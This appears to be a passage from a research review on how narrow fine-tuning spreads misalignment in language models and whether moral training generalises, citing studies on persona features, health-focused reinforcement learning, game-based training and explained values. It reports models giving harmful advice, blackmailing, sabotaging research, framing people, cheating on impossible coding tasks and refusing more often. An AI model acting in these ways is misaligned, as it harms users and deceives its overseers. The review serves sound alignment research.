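Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and found it in eight other fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers,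 without giving it any to imitate, also caused misalignment.

The effect spreads much further in some cases than in others. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the same field as the training. They scored each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse. For example, a model that deceived people 20 per cent of the time before training and 60 per cent afterwards would score (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost no change.

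The average score was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's score may be low because the training method adjusted less of its unusual architecture. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its high score. Gemma-4-31B's score was 0.43 for deception but almost zero for making up facts. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but it did increase discrimination, a harm those questions alone would not have revealed.

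### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters a model learns about from ordinary text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, and found one that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. On their account, training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice and who also does other bad things. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to web documents about villains and domination.

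There are rival explanations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, discuss whether new training overwrites earlier safety training, and cite evidence that a model can learn to be harmful in general more easily than in one field only. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that existing explanations depend too heavily on subjective ways of manipulating a model's internal activity. Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody can yet test the accounts against one another, because the evidence for each comes from different models, data and training methods.

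Narrow training can change conduct in unrelated areas, but it doesn't follow that good conduct spreads as easily as bad conduct. Wang and colleagues' training on correct advice could hardly have shown that it does, because GPT-4o already behaved well on their questions. They came closer when they retrained a misaligned model on good examples. Just 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and the same number of correct answers about health reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But this training may only have restored good behaviour the model had already learned.

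Even good examples can cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The answers with the most upvotes caused some misalignment, though less than those with the most downvotes.

### Rewarding good conduct in one field

The most direct evidence that good conduct can spread comes from OpenAI. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares two models whose training was the same except for 5 per cent of it. In that 5 per cent, one model was rewarded for beneficial behaviour in conversations about health, while the other received more of the standard training.

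The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and so was one decline. One test gave the models impossible programming tasks to see whether they would cheat. The score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1, which is a large improvement but still a poor result.

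The subject matter of the conversations is unlikely to explain such gains. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on conversations from many fields and rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. It improved significantly on seven of ten tests. A control model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for being generally helpful and following instructions, and it did not improve significantly on any of the tests.

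The model rewarded for good traits also refused more requests than the standard model, 23.9 per cent compared with 13.2 per cent on the alignment tests and 2.7 per cent compared with 1.5 per cent in everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the comparison covered only questions that both models answered.

This is good evidence that moral training can carry over to unfamiliar fields, but weaker evidence that it carries over to unfamiliar moral considerations. A model rewarded for admitting that it is unsure about a drug may also admit that it is unsure about a computer program, since honesty matters in both fields. The result gives much less reason to think the model would give proper weight to an old promise or a debt of gratitude if neither had ever mattered in its training.

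It is also unclear how well good training protects a model from bad training later. After training on bad medical advice, the model rewarded for good traits lost 0.08 on a general test of misalignment, while a comparison model lost 0.36. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried to improve models' conduct earlier, by changing the text they first learned from. Those models behaved better at first, but narrow harmful training made them as misaligned as the others.

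### Learning morals from a game

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, ran a smaller experiment that shows more clearly what can go wrong. They trained a small language model on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The game was played repeatedly, and in training the model's opponent copied the model's previous move.

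Tennant and colleagues trained one version of the model by deducting 3 points whenever it defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. They trained another with a utilitarian reward, the two players' combined score. They then tested both versions on four other games, with new labels for the actions.

The rule against betraying a cooperator carried over well. But the utilitarian version cooperated almost every time in every game, including one where the players sometimes needed to defect to get the highest combined score. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating adds 2 points to the combined score whatever the other player does. The training therefore rewarded "maximise the combined score" and "always cooperate" equally, and the model seems to have learned the simpler habit. Tennant and colleagues also suggest that the model may not have been able to account for its opponent's last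 move.

Swapping the meanings of the original labels changed the model's behaviour, so the model had partly learned to associate a label with being good. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had generalised.

*Pedagogical Games*, presented at a 2026 conference, answers part of this objection. Training a model only on numerical games reduced its harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35 per cent. This worked only with public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, and only when the games' difficulty suited the model's ability. Two-player games, like those Tennant and colleagues used, did not have this effect.

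### Reasons and verdicts

The Andersons' program learned from verdicts on whether to accept or challenge particular refusals. An ethicist could explain the reason for each verdict, but the program could not use the explanation. Language models can learn from explanations, and two studies published in May 2026 suggest that this helps.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios in which Anthropic's model Claude works on its own and could advance its goals by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model resists the temptation reduced the figure only to 15 per cent. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the figure fell to about 3 per cent.

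The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. These were much less like the test, but 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of them worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios. The quality of the advice was crucial. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without that step the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

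This is strong evidence that examples of the right action are not enough. It is less clear that the reasons made the difference, because the better answers also stressed openness and respect for human decisions. A cleaner experiment would keep the actions, length and tone the same and change only the reasons.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasons. They trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy's documents gave the reason that people should be able to afford things, and the second's gave a liking for American culture. Both copies then received identical training on the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political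 questions. The reasons each copy had learned first therefore affected how the same cheese training carried over to other subjects.

The method also worked on scenarios like Anthropic's. Training on both explanatory documents and examples of good conduct reduced misconduct from 68 to 5 per cent in one open model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Training on examples with written reasoning alone reduced it only to 48 and 14 per cent respectively. But with enough examples, the second model did about as well without the documents.

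*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a small model that was rewarded for arguing well in a tournament where it judged the quality of its own moral arguments. Its verdicts became more decisive and depended less on the order of the options, but its moral judgment did not improve. It also became more willing to accept users' framing of a problem and worse at interpreting fables.

### Why the companies prefer explained values

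AI companies now rely more on explained values in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out such rules itself, and to find the best action in situations the rules don't anticipate. When it announced the document, the company argued that models can use good judgment in new situations only if they understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. It also acknowledged that specific rules can make a model more predictable.

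OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behaviour. In October, OpenAI reorganised the framework around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It also says OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

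These are reasons to expect explained values to work better, but they are not measurements. Li and colleagues observe that developers have largely chosen between rules and explanations by philosophical argument. They compared the approaches using three documents that shared the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third added many more detailed rules. The last two were the same length.

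Both longer documents led to better conduct than the bare rules. Explanations were more effective than extra rules at stopping a model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. In one model, the rate of this fault fell from 20 per cent with the bare rules to 2 per cent with explanations and 12 per cent with more rules. In another, it fell from 6 per cent to zero with explanations and 2 per cent with more rules. The results support Anthropic's view that explanations help, but they also support the view that five rules were too few. An experiment with five rules and one kind of misconduct can't settle how a company should write guidance for every part of life.

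### Reading a rule's reach

The Andersons' training examples could be generalized in more than one way, and so could the cheese preferences that Li and colleagues used to train their models. But once somebody has supplied the scores, a person can read the published clauses of the Andersons' rule and work out what it recommends before anyone uses it. Li and colleagues had to ask their models about art and politics to find out what the models had learned from the cheese preferences.

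Developers may also eventually be able to predict some of how far the effects of training will carry over. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on each test question before harmful training to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards. Their predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in their tests. Developers could use these methods to decide where to look for problems, but they would still have to test the model's conduct.

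### What a convincing test would include

Suppose developers train a model only on medical cases, rewarding it for respecting competent patients' refusals and telling them the truth about risks. To see whether this training carries over to other areas, they could test the model on problems about wills, school exams and house repairs, preferably chosen by people who had not seen the training cases. Testing it on more medical cases would show little about this.

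The test should also include considerations that never mattered in training. A landlord might understand that his tenants' boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, refuse to repair it, and tell the model that manages his e-mail to stop reminding him. A model that had only learned to accept informed refusals would obey. To do well, it would have to recognise that this refusal endangers other people, which a patient's refusal usually does not. Without cases like this, testers could wrongly conclude that a model had learned a general principle, as they might have done with Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model if they had tested it only on games that reward cooperation.

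Testers should give the model a simulated e-mail account and see whether it tells anyone about the dangerous boiler, rather than only ask what it would do. They should also make the situation hard to recognise as a test. In the experiment with conversations from many fields, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points over 53 tests, but only 3.6 points on the 16 based on data from real use.

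Testers should train the comparison model on the same medical conversations but reward it for ordinary helpfulness, so that any difference comes from the moral training. They should also measure refusals and general ability, since a model that refuses everything or no longer understands the landlord's message may seem harmless. They should repeat the training several times, which Domingues and colleagues could not afford, and record in advance which kinds of conduct they expect to improve.

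If a model is trained to pass the test, its result won't show whether its moral training carries over to other areas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had practised on scenarios like those in Anthropic's tests and almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A model could also learn to apply one set of principles without being able to apply another. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) proposes pairing each training question with a set of principles drawn at random from a large pool, so that the model practises reasoning from whatever principles it is given. Testers could then check whether it can apply principles from outside the pool.

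Finally, a model should take the test again after any further training, even training that seems unrelated to ethics. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training on general helpfulness lowered a model's scores on 10 of 16 aspects of moral reasoning, while training on programming raised them on 12. The gains from programming appeared in English but not in Hindi, partly because of differences in the language the models answered in.
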